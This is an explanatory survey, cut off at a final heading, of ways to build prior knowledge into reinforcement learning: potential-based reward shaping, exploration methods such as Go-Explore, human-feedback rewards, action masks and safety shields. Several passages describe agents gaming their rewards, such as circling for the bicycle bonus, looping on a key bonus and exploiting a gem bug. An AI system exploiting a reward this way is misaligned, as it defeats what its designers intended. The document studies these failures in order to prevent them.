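The designer meant the bonus as a hint, but the agent now earns the most reward by collecting it in a loop and never opening the door. A better learning algorithm would not fix this, since it would find the same loop sooner.

With a bonus below about 0.18 points, going to the door is worth more than the loop. But if the door were 100 steps away, the limit would be about 0.07, so the designer would have to know the length of the route in advance to choose the bonus.

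Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with an agent that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned a reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal.

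### Paying for differences in potential

The 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, has a general solution. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), and each move from s to s′ earns a shaping reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it goes back. In the key game, let the potential be 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including when the episode is over:

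| Move | Potential before and after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0, then 1 | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 |
| Carry it one step | 1, then 1 | 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 |
| Drop it | 1, then 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Open the door, which ends the episode | 1, then 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

Picking up the key and dropping it one step later now earns 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, however often the agent repeats it. The shaping rewards on the way to the door also add up to 0, but the door itself is worth 9.0 points, so it is again the better choice.

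This works for any potential because the sum telescopes. Over an episode of N moves, the discounted shaping rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᴺ⁻¹(γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)) = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which the agent can't influence because it depends only on where the episode started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policies don't change.

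The same argument works from any point in the game. If Q is the value of an action without shaping and Q′ its value with shaping, then

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state doesn't change which action is best. Klassen points out that the identity holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some task unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had published a similar invariance result in 1975, and later work extended it to potentials that change over time.

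### When the guarantee holds

The potential has to be zero at the end of an episode. Otherwise the sum still contains γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on how the agent finished. Suppose holding the key has a potential of 10, opening the door uses up the key, and landing on the spikes ends the episode. If the designer forgets to reset the potential to zero, an agent that picks up the key and then jumps onto the spikes keeps 0.99² × 10 ≈ 9.8 points. Going to the door is worth only 9.0, so the agent learns to jump onto the spikes instead.

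Time limits can introduce the same bias, because they may stop the agent in a state with a high potential. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that every practical task has a time limit. It describes an earlier method that avoids the bias but doubles the computation.

The potential also has to depend on the true state of the game, which is harder to arrange when the agent learns from pixels. If nothing on the screen shows whether the agent is carrying the key, a program that uses only the image can't assign the right potential. An unreliable detector could also bring back the loop. If it detects the key when the agent arrives in a state but misses it when the agent leaves, the agent gets the reward for picking up the key but never the matching deduction. In a simulator, the designer can avoid these problems by calculating the potential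 from privileged information in the game's memory.

### Why a safe potential can still slow learning

The theorem covers which policies are best, but not how long the agent takes to find one. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner that receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which speeds up learning if it is accurate and slows it down if the agent has to unlearn it.

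For example, a designer might base the potential on the distance to the locked door and forget about the key. If the key is in the opposite direction, the shaping penalizes every step towards it, and at first the agent will tend to stay near the door. It can still learn to fetch the key, but perhaps later than an agent without shaping. A potential calculated from a knowledge graph with wrong facts can cause a similar delay.

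The ideal potential is V*(s), the return the best policy would earn from state s. With this potential, the best action has an average shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can judge its choices without looking further ahead. Nobody knows V* in advance, but a rough estimate may still help.

Ng, Harada and Russell tried such estimates in a grid world where the agent loses 1 point per step and moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. They assumed the agent would get about 0.8 squares closer to the goal per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square 16 moves from the goal, for example, has a potential of −20. In another version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, so the potential also depended on how many flags it already had.

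In more complex tasks, the gain in speed can be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based rewards with ordinary shaping for a humanoid robot and found that they made learning only marginally faster. But the designer didn't have to choose the size of the potential-based rewards as carefully.

### Bonuses that depend on the action

Some reward-shaping methods that preserve the best policies work badly in long games. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of precise moves apart. The tests used a bonus from random network distillation (RND), a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This bonus contains no expert knowledge, but the methods accept any kind of bonus.

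One method, PBIM, lets the agent collect bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all on the last step. Discounting makes a late deduction count for less, so PBIM must enlarge it. With γ at 0.99, cancelling a 1-point bonus after about 1,000 steps takes a deduction of around 23,000 points. The agents trained with PBIM never scored, although Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once. A related method that subtracted each bonus one step after giving it did better than PBIM but worse than plain RND.

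They also tested PIES, which gradually reduces the bonus's influence to zero. The agent did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. PIES preserves the best policy, but that helps little if the agent still needs the bonus to find rewards.

Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only if it would alter which actions look best. It estimates the returns from the game's reward and from bonuses separately. Suppose the current policy is worth 5 points in some state, dropping the key is worth only 4, and there are no future bonuses. A bonus of 3 would raise the value of dropping the key to 7. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 1, so dropping the key still looks slightly worse than the current policy. It would leave a bonus of 0.5 unchanged. If an action is at least as good as the current policy according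 to the game's reward, ADOPS can raise a bonus that is low enough to make the action look worse.

This lets a designer reward particular actions, which ordinary potentials don't allow. Earlier researchers had extended potentials to actions, but the agent had to remove them from its Q-values at the end.

All three versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than the earlier methods with the same kind of guarantee. The best version, which phases in the corrections during training, also beat plain RND (20 runs each, p = 0.038), though this evidence is fairly weak because the study made many comparisons. The proof assumes accurate value estimates, but a learning agent's estimates are poor at the start, which is why Forbes and colleagues tried phasing in the corrections.

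### How much exploration shaping can save

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out how much exploration a good shaping reward can save. They note that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and usually write their own rewards, which may be biased. They suggest that shaping is popular because it can rule out whole regions of states, whereas a general exploration method must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once.

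In their method, the expert supplies Ṽ(s), a rough estimate of the reward still available from each state. A number β describes how far this estimate may fall short of the true value:

V*(s) ≤ β · Ṽ(s)

The agent gets a bonus of roughly Ṽ/√n for an action it has tried n times, so the bonus shrinks as the agent repeats the action. The bonus is smaller in unpromising states, where Ṽ is low, so the agent explores them less. The agent also caps its estimate of a state's value at β · Ṽ(s).

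Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a maze. The best route leads right and is worth 8 points, and the expert's estimate for the left half is 4. If β is 1.5, the left half can't be worth more than 6, so the agent soon stops going there. If β is 2.5, the limit is 10, and the agent may have to search the left half.

Gupta and colleagues proved an upper limit on regret, the total reward an agent loses during training compared with always using the best policy. The main part of this limit grows with the square root of the number of states that the hint can't rule out. Halving that number reduces the main part by about 29%, which means the agent needs half as many episodes to bring its average loss down to a given level.

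The simulations were consistent with this. Shaping helped a lot in a maze where the agent started between two corridors, one of which led nowhere, and much less in a single corridor, where there was only one way to go. Capping the value estimates usually helped more than adjusting the bonus. Choosing β during training worked about as well as knowing it in advance, unless the hint was very inaccurate. In the corridors, a poor hint along the only route to the goal slowed the agent considerably.

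The simulations used small mazes and no neural networks. The hints were distorted versions of the true state values, which a human expert wouldn't know. The results show how much a good hint can help, but not whether people can provide one.

### Letting the agent test the expert's reward

If nobody knows how good the advice is, the agent can compare it with its own learning. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) treats the comparison as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The agent learns one set of values from the task's reward and another from the expert's reward. Before each episode, it chooses which set to follow, and afterwards it records how much task reward it earned.

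An ordinary bandit algorithm tends to follow the expert's advice for too long. In one test, the agent had to cross a 20 by 20 grid to reach a goal worth 100 points, losing 0.1 points per step. The advice led to a nearer goal worth only 5. Following it earns about 3 points almost immediately, while an untrained agent that wanders for the full 2,000 steps loses 200. An algorithm that compares past results will therefore favor the advice, although the agent could eventually earn about 96 points without it.

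Satsangi and Behboudian's main method, UPIES, therefore estimates how much reward each option could yield in the remaining episodes. It assumes both options improve with practice, so it fits a small neural network that can only predict rising returns. It adds a bonus for the option it has tried less often, then picks the one with the higher total.

With the misleading advice, UPIES found the distant goal almost as quickly as an agent without advice, while a standard bandit algorithm kept following the expert. Good advice sped up learning, and advice that pointed in exactly the wrong direction caused only a short delay. UPIES also helped a DQN agent learn Pong from pixels, with an expert reward of 0.01 for each action that matched a trained agent's choice. The Pong test included only helpful advice, so the evidence that UPIES can reject bad advice comes from the grid.

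A simpler method, LPIES, follows the expert half the time and the agent's own policy the other half until the expert's average return falls below the agent's. It then drops the expert permanently. This requires fewer assumptions, but one unlucky stretch could make it discard a good expert.

### Turning human feedback into reward

A person can shape an agent's reward by judging its behaviour instead of writing a formula. In *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a person watches recordings of the agent and marks actions and states as good or bad. They can also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording. A neural network learns to predict these judgements, which lets the program reward the agent in situations the person has never seen.

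The network has ten outputs for actions and ten for states, each trained on a different random sample of the judgements. If the ten disagree too much, the program ignores the prediction. Otherwise it calculates the reward as

r = game reward + 0.2 · (action judged best) + 0.1 · (state judged good)

where each judgement counts as 1 or 0.

Xiao and colleagues chose two Atari games with delayed rewards. In Bowling, the points for knocking down all the pins arrive only after the next turn. In Skiing, the player learns only at the end how many gates they passed. A person gave 500 judgements in Bowling and 5,000 in Skiing before the agent started learning, and more during training.

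Over five runs, the agent averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4% more than a human expert, while double DQN scored 70.5. In Skiing, it scored −4,400, about the same as the expert and better than a player that simply followed the feedback network. The agent also learns from the game, so the person's judgements don't have to limit its performance.

In Bowling, however, most of the gain seems to have come from the feedback. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018) had already used 15 minutes of feedback to train an agent that beat humans at the game. That agent averaged about 180 without using the game's reward.

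Judgements about actions were also more useful than judgements about states. In Bowling, an agent that received only judgements about actions did nearly as well as one that received both kinds, but judgements about states alone weren't enough for a high score. This may be because knowing that a state is good doesn't show the agent how to reach it.

FRESH doesn't use potentials, so it can have the same problem as the key bonus. The agent gets 0.1 points for every step it spends in a state that the network rates as good. If γ is 0.99, staying there forever is worth 10 points, whereas the program clips each of the game's own rewards to at most 1 point. Xiao and colleagues noticed that agents could get stuck early in training, and added a penalty for when the screen barely changed. The penalty worked in their experiments, but it wouldn't stop a loop in which the screen keeps changing. They suggest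 that future work convert the feedback into potentials.

### Using knowledge to decide where to explore

Exploration bonuses can also fail without creating a loop. An agent may find two promising areas, use up the bonuses near the entrance of one, then leave to explore the other. By the time it has finished, nothing draws it back to the first area, and it may have forgotten the way. Random exploratory moves can also knock it off a difficult route before it reaches anything new. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) designed *Go-Explore* to avoid both problems.

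Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the moves that led to them. It picks a place from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then makes random moves for up to 100 steps. It adds any new places to the archive and repeats the process. If it finds a higher-scoring route to a known place, or a shorter one with the same score, it replaces the old route.

The program needs a way to decide whether a place is new, because almost every screen image is slightly different. It groups similar states into "cells", and this is where human knowledge can enter. The version without game knowledge shrinks the picture to 11 by 8 grey pixels with only a few shades, and treats identical small pictures as one cell. For Montezuma's Revenge, the version with knowledge defines a cell by:

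- the room number
- the player's position, to the nearest 16 by 16 pixels
- the level
- the rooms where the player found the keys they are holding

The same spot with and without a key therefore counts as two cells, so the agent will explore it again once it can open doors. An enemy's movement doesn't create a new cell. For Pitfall, another difficult Atari game, the cells use only the room and position. Hand-written detectors extract these facts from the pixels, using the researchers' knowledge of each game's map.

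This exploration produces a list of moves that works only if the game behaves identically every time. A second phase turns the list into a policy that can cope with variation. This phase places the agent near the end of a successful route and trains it with PPO until it scores at least as well as the route. The starting point then moves back gradually until the agent can play from the beginning. The final network takes only pixels as input, with no room numbers or positions.

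### What the cells added

The table compares the two versions and includes the results of an improved system from *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021). The final scores come from games with random variation.

| | Without game knowledge | With game knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Montezuma's Revenge** | | |
| Rooms found, 2019 | 35 | 238 |
| Frames needed to solve level 1, 2019 | 640 million | 57.6 million |
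| Final average score, 2019 | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| Final average score, 2021 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| **Pitfall** | | |
| Rooms found, 2019 | 22 | 255 (all) |
| Final average score, 2019 | found no reward | 59,494 |
| Final average score, 2021 | 6,954 | 102,571 |

In 2019, the exploration phase with knowledge solved an average of 9.1 levels of Montezuma's Revenge in about half as many frames as the version without knowledge used in total. Without knowledge, 57 of 100 runs solved the first level, and one of those solved the second. The 2021 average with knowledge was higher than the human world record of 1.2 million points. The best 2019 agent scored over 18 million in a single game, but only after the researchers removed the usual time limit.

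The final scores in Montezuma's Revenge exaggerate what the knowledge contributed. Every level after the third is nearly identical, so an agent that can solve level 3 can repeat what it has learned. In 2019, the networks with knowledge trained on routes through three levels but went on to solve about 50. The time needed to solve level 1 is a better comparison, and there the knowledge made exploration about 11 times faster. This slightly understates the difference, because the average without knowledge excludes runs that never solved the level.

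The version with domain knowledge could also use the level number to prefer cells in the highest level it had reached, so it spent less time on a bug that lets the player collect gems in a treasure room indefinitely. In 51 of the 57 successful runs without domain knowledge, the highest-scoring route exploited this bug, and the researchers had to exclude such routes before training the final network. In 2021, considering whether the program had already visited neighbouring cells greatly improved the results in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in Pitfall.

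The choice of cells matters in Pitfall because many rooms look almost the same but require different actions. Defining cells by small greyscale images can therefore group different rooms together, and using the room number avoids this. The final network received only pixels, so it also had trouble distinguishing the rooms and couldn't learn the full routes found in the exploration phase. Ecoffet and colleagues had to train it on shorter ones.

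The savings are also limited to exploration. Training the final network for Montezuma's Revenge took another 4.35 billion frames without expert knowledge and 4.59 billion with it, several times as many as either version needed to explore.

### The need to return to a saved state

Go-Explore returns to an earlier cell by loading a saved state of the game. It could instead repeat the recorded moves if the game always responded in the same way, but loading reduced the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten. A robot learning in the real world can't do either. Most of the agents compared with Go-Explore had to deal with random variation throughout training, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this advantage is acceptable when only the finished agent has to work under realistic conditions, since robots often train in simulators.

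Exploring without random variation can also produce routes that are useless in practice. In an example from Ecoffet and colleagues, an agent has to cross a busy road. If the cars always arrive at the same times, the agent may find a precisely timed dash between them and choose it over a longer route across a bridge. Later training could not make the dash safe. Their 2021 system can avoid this problem by using a trained policy to return to earlier cells, which lets it explore with random variation from the start.

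In the 2021 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues also tested the same knowledge in two roles. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and received a reward only if it succeeded. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. Go-Explore used cells based on the researchers' knowledge of the task, and quickly found a way to reach every shelf. Another agent received a bonus for reaching any of the same cells that it had rarely visited. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore needed for exploration, that agent still hadn't placed the object on the right shelf once. It received bonuses for touching the object, but never learned to grasp it reliably.

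## Action masks and what happens when the knowledge is wrong

Shaping and exploration guides leave every action available to the agent, but an action mask removes some. In the key-and-door game, a designer might forbid "open" unless the agent is facing a door, so that it never wastes time trying to open walls. The agent has less to learn if the rule is right, but it has no way to discover that the rule is wrong.

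### How a mask works

A policy network gives every action a score, called a logit, and a softmax makes each action's probability proportional to exp(score). A mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number, so its probability is practically zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that all have a score of 1. Without a mask, each has a probability of 0.25. If the third is forbidden, the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

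The mask also changes what the agent learns from its experience. If the agent takes the first action and gets a return of 1, training without a mask pushes the four scores in the direction (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). With the mask, the direction is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the forbidden action's score doesn't change. Huang and Ontañón proved that this is a correct update for the masked policy, so PPO and similar methods work with masks without modification.

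### Why removing actions speeds up learning

The simplest benefit is that the agent wastes fewer moves. Huang and Ontañón trained PPO agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, where the agent selects one of its units by its location on the map. Usually two units are worth selecting, so a random choice of location finds one 12.5% of the time on a 4 by 4 map, but only about 0.35% on a 24 by 24 map.

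They compared a mask on this choice with the usual alternative, a penalty for invalid actions. They also tested what happened when they took the mask away after training. The table shows average returns over four runs:

| Map | Mask | Best penalty setting | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

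Agents penalized for invalid actions rarely found any reward on the larger maps. The largest penalty, 1 point per invalid action, prevented learning even on the smallest map, probably because it discouraged the agent from trying anything.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found a less obvious benefit of masks. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, "descend" works only on a staircase. An agent without a mask also tries it in many places where it does nothing, so training lowers the action's probability. Because the network uses the same layers for every state, the probability also falls on staircases the agent hasn't reached yet. It dropped from 2.3% (1 in 43) to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, so the agent almost never tries to descend when it finally reaches a staircase.

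For a simplified network, they proved that this probability is at most

e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K grows with every update before the agent first reaches the staircase. If K is 5, for example, an agent with 43 actions would try to descend less than once in 6,000 attempts. A mask prevents this because failed attempts never happen. The unmasked agent did recover eventually, and its final score with their strongest network was 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the masked agent. The mask's main benefit was therefore speed.

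The masked agent also came to depend on the mask, because it had never needed to learn where an action works. Without the mask, its score fell from 45.6 to −0.9, a much bigger drop than in the strategy game. Zabounidis and colleagues fixed this by also training the network to predict which actions are valid, a method they call feasibility classification. When these predictions replaced the mask, the agent scored 43.2.

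### Why a wrong mask can't be unlearned

Suppose every best policy has to take action a* in some state s*, and a mask forbids a* there. Let V* be the return of the best policies. The best result is then out of reach:

1. A policy that obeys the mask never takes a* in s*, so it isn't one of the best policies, and its return is below V*.
2. With a finite number of states and actions, there are only finitely many policies that choose a fixed action in each state. One of them is the best policy the mask allows.
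3. By step 1, the return of that policy is below V* as well, so no amount of training can reach V*.

In the key game from the section on shaping, picking up the key and walking to the door was worth about 9 points. If a mask forbids picking up the key, the most the agent can earn is 0. A badly chosen potential can't lower the maximum this way, because it leaves the best policies unchanged.

The argument doesn't apply to moves that the rules of the game make impossible, so a mask that forbids only those is safe. But designers can also put their opinions into a mask. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) tests four masks on a paint shop scheduling problem. One removes invalid moves. The others force particular choices of storage lane, such as always using a fast lane when possible, so their quality depends on the designer's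 reasoning.

### The same facts as features, rewards and a mask

*The Mechanism Matters* (Mohammed Sameer Syed, July 2026) tested how much this risk matters in practice by giving the same agent the same knowledge in three forms. The main task was DoorKey-5x5, a small version of the key-and-door grid world described earlier, where the agent gets a reward only at the goal.

The knowledge was a small artificial knowledge graph. Three of its facts mattered for the task: the agent can pick up keys, keys open doors, and the door blocks the way to the goal. Syed supplied them to a PPO agent in these ways:

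- As features: the agent receives extra inputs, such as whether it is carrying a key.
- As shaping: the potential is 1 for carrying the key, plus 2 for an open door in view, plus 1 for the goal in view, all multiplied by 0.5.
- As a mask: the agent can always move, but it can pick up or open only what the graph lists as suitable. If the graph contains no facts at all about what can be picked up, the mask allows picking up anything, and likewise for opening.

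Each feature and each part of the potential counts only if the graph contains the matching fact. As a control, Syed also shuffled the graph, which kept the number of facts the same but mixed up which things they connected. The table shows the area under the learning curve over 30 runs of 120,000 steps, and how many runs solved the task:

| Form of knowledge | Correct graph | Shuffled graph | Runs solved, correct graph |
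|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | | 21 |
| Features | 0.43 | no clear change | |
| Shaping | 0.65 | 0.45 | 29 |
| Mask | 0.69 | 0.34 | 26 |

Shaping and the mask both made learning much faster, and shuffling removed most or all of the gain. The features added little because they repeated what the agent could already see, much like the robot arm's constant description. A trained graph network used the same facts better, reaching an area of 0.585 against 0.37 without knowledge, but over ten runs this difference could easily be due to chance.

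Syed concludes that the benefit comes from the structure of the graph. The shuffle shows that the facts have to be right, but it is weaker evidence that the graph itself matters, because some of the useful knowledge is in the program around it. Someone had already decided that an open door is worth 2 points, and the fact "keys open doors" only switches that reward on, so three hand-written rules might have worked just as well.

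The pattern was similar in five other grid worlds, with ten runs each. In two that had no keys or doors, the knowledge made little difference. In the three hardest, the agent without knowledge learned almost nothing, with areas of at most 0.02. The mask reached 0.21 to 0.37, and shaping reached 0.14 to 0.18.

### Missing and false facts

Syed then removed some of the three key facts, or replaced them with false ones such as "keys open green". The rest of the graph stayed the same. In these tests, with 15 runs per condition, the area without any knowledge was again 0.39:

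| Key facts in the graph | Shaping | Mask | Needed actions the mask blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.00 | 81.6% |
| One | 0.53 | 0.27 | 53.3% |
| Two | 0.52 | 0.34 | 28.6% |
| All three | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Three false ones | 0.42 | 0.00 | 81.6% |

When the facts were false, shaping did about as well as no knowledge, but the mask made the task unsolvable. Even when two of the three facts were correct and the third was missing rather than false, the agent with a mask did slightly worse than the agent without knowledge.

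The last column shows how often the mask stopped a randomly moving agent from picking up the key when facing it, or from opening the door when it had the key. The percentages rise in nearly equal steps, which suggests that a single missing fact caused most of the damage. If facts go missing at random, the fact that the agent can pick up keys will be absent from a third of the graphs with two facts, two thirds of those with one, and all of those with none. A third of the 81.6% measured with no facts is 27.2%, and two thirds is 54.4%, both close to the measured values. So the 28.6% measured with two facts probably reflects a mix of agents that could never pick up the key and agents that always could, rather than each agent losing about a quarter of its chances.

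With false facts, the mask blocked 13.4% of all actions on average, about half as many as with a correct graph. It still hurt the agent because it blocked the actions the agent needed.

An empty graph would also have been safer than an incomplete one. With no facts about picking things up, this mask allows the agent to pick up anything. Once the graph lists a few suitable objects, the mask treats every other object as unsuitable, so an expert who writes down most of what they know could do more harm than one who writes down nothing.

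### Discouraging an action instead of forbidding it

A soft mask is a compromise. It subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of a doubtful action, so the action becomes unlikely but stays possible. With four equal scores and a penalty of 3, the doubtful action has a probability of

e^(−3) / (3 + e^(−3)) ≈ 0.016

The agent would still try the penalized action about once in 60 moves, and if the action turned out well, training could raise its score enough to cancel the penalty.

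Syed compared hard and soft masks over ten runs each. The table shows the solve rates:

| Key facts in the graph | Hard mask | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Two | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Three false ones | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The soft mask did better than the hard mask when facts were missing, but it benefited less from a complete graph, with an area under the learning curve of 0.52 compared with 0.77. It hardly helped when facts were false. A smaller penalty might have helped, but it would also have weakened the useful advice.

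### Where the comparison may not carry over

Shaping hurt another learner Syed tested, tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each observation and action. A correct mask raised the area under its learning curve from 0.26 to 0.38, but correct shaping lowered it to 0.13. Syed attributes this to the extra rewards being large compared with the rare task reward, and says PPO is less affected because it averages over batches and rescales the advantages. Weaker shaping restored the area to the level without knowledge, but the final solve rate stayed close to zero at every shaping strength, compared with 0.53 without shaping.

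The theorem about potentials doesn't rule this out, and strictly speaking it doesn't apply here, because the potential depended on what the agent could see. Turning away from an open door lowered the potential even though nothing in the game had changed.

The study's only real-world test found no effect. Syed trained agents to choose fluid and drug doses for patients with sepsis, using only records of past treatment from 16,912 intensive-care stays, and gave some agents facts from a medical database. The agents' estimated value was 8.83 without the facts, 8.79 with features and 8.87 with shaping, and each estimate was uncertain by almost 0.3. Two of the five medical concepts that the methods relied on had no connections in the graph, which may be why the facts didn't help. Syed didn't test a mask, the riskiest method, in this setting, where a wrong one could do the most harm, because designing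 a medically valid mask would have been a large project of its own.

The grid-world results have limits too. The grids are tiny, and the agent receives a code for each square in view, so it doesn't have to recognise a key from pixels. An agent learning from pixels would also need an object detector for its mask, and mistaking the key for another object could block the agent just as a missing fact does. The knowledge was artificial, and each false fact was a separate random error, whereas real databases may have related errors, such as missing every fact about one object. Syed also tested only one rule for building hard masks, and a different rule might be less fragile.

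### Learning a mask from pictures

*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) deals with the problem of recognition. In one of its tasks, the agent fills in a small Sudoku board shown as a picture of handwritten digits. A person writes the rules, for example that the agent may put a 1 in a cell only if its row and column have no other 1. Nobody labels the digits, and after each move the program is told only whether the board breaks a rule.

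A network assigns probabilities to the possible readings m of the picture s. A logical structure built from the rules gives impossible readings, such as a cell that contains both a 1 and a 2, a probability of zero. The chance that action a is allowed is then

P(a | s) = Σ Pr(m | s), summed over the readings m in which a is allowed

If a move is allowed in two readings with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and in no others, its estimated probability of being legal is their sum, 0.9. Training raises this estimate if the move turns out to be legal and lowers it if not. When the agent plays, the mask uses only the most likely reading and forbids every move that is illegal in it.

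The agent made an illegal move in 2.5% of training episodes on 5 by 5 boards, compared with 100% for PPO and 53.7% for an earlier method with learned soft masks. Its final reward was 0.8, compared with −2.2 for PPO and −1.4 for the earlier method. Because of the rules, training on one illegal move also made the agent less likely to make four related moves, whereas an agent that was only penalized for violations learned to avoid just the one it had seen.

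The program has to prepare its logical structure in advance, and that structure can grow exponentially with the number of facts and rules. A 5 by 5 Sudoku board needs 125 yes-or-no facts and 782 constraints. The method also assumes that the rules are correct, and Han and colleagues leave the problem of wrong rules to future work. Most violations happened early, before the network could read the digits, which is acceptable in Sudoku but not for a robot whose first mistake could injure somebody.

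### Shields

A shield is a mask that a program calculates from a formal safety rule, and it works from the first step of training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), one example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The agent opens and closes a valve, and has to leave it in each position for at least three seconds. The designer writes these requirements in temporal logic, where G means "always" and X means "one step later". For example,

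G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

means that whenever the valve closes, it must stay closed for two more steps.

The shield also needs a rough model of the tank, in which each second up to 2 litres flow in when the valve is open and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The program assumes that the environment always does the worst thing the model allows. It starts with the forbidden states and works backwards, adding every state from which the environment could force the agent into one of them. When there are no more states to add, those left out are safe, and the shield allows only actions that keep the agent in these safe states.

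The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank, and by then it would be too late to close the valve.

A designer can place the shield before the agent, where it works like an ordinary mask, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second version works with an agent that is already trained. However, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on.

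Alshiekh and colleagues tested a DQN agent that drove a simulated car around a block. With a shield, it learned faster and never crashed, while the agent without one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, where the agent learned from pixels, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. The agent never broke this rule, and its learning curve was about the same as without the shield. But the shield read the oxygen level and depth from the game's simulator, so the experiment didn't test safety from pixels alone.

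### When a mistake is too expensive to learn from

Hard constraints are most justified when even one mistake is unacceptable. An agent learns from a crash penalty only after it crashes, and shaping doesn't limit what the agent tries while it learns. Even good agents may not learn to be safe. In 2021, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety rules for 31 Atari games and found that the best agents available violated most of them.

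Larger penalties don't necessarily make an agent safe. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents without a shield were generally less safe despite a strong penalty, because more frequent positive rewards outweighed it.

A shield can also be too cautious. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated delivery drone that the wind sometimes blows off course. With a shield that allowed no risk of hitting a building, the drone took a long detour and earned less reward. With shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk within the next 20 steps, it learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield. The limit applies to each decision separately, so the risks can add up. An agent that takes ten independent 5% risks has about a 40% chance of at least one crash.

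The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) built a Seaquest shield that assumed the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step. After training, they changed the game so that oxygen ran out twice as fast once it reached a certain level. The agent with this shield had met the safety requirement in every training game but failed in every changed game. Their adaptive system checks its assumptions during play, corrects any that prove false and recalculates the shield. If necessary, it drops less important goals, such as reaching every diver. The agent with this system met the requirement every time, although its average score fell from 225 in the normal game to 59 in the changed one.

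The mask in Syed's grid world forbade too much because some of its facts were false, whereas a false assumption in Seaquest made the shield forbid too little. Designers therefore have to decide what the agent may do in situations the knowledge doesn't cover. In DoorKey, picking up the wrong object wastes a few steps, so allowing anything the graph doesn't mention is reasonable. Near a cliff, it is better to forbid any action that hasn't been shown to be safe, even if the agent learns more slowly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that permits more actions as its model, which is learned from data, improves. Because the shield accounts for uncertainty in the model, it can guarantee safety with high confidence from the start.

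## What the knowledge costs people, and language models as a substitute

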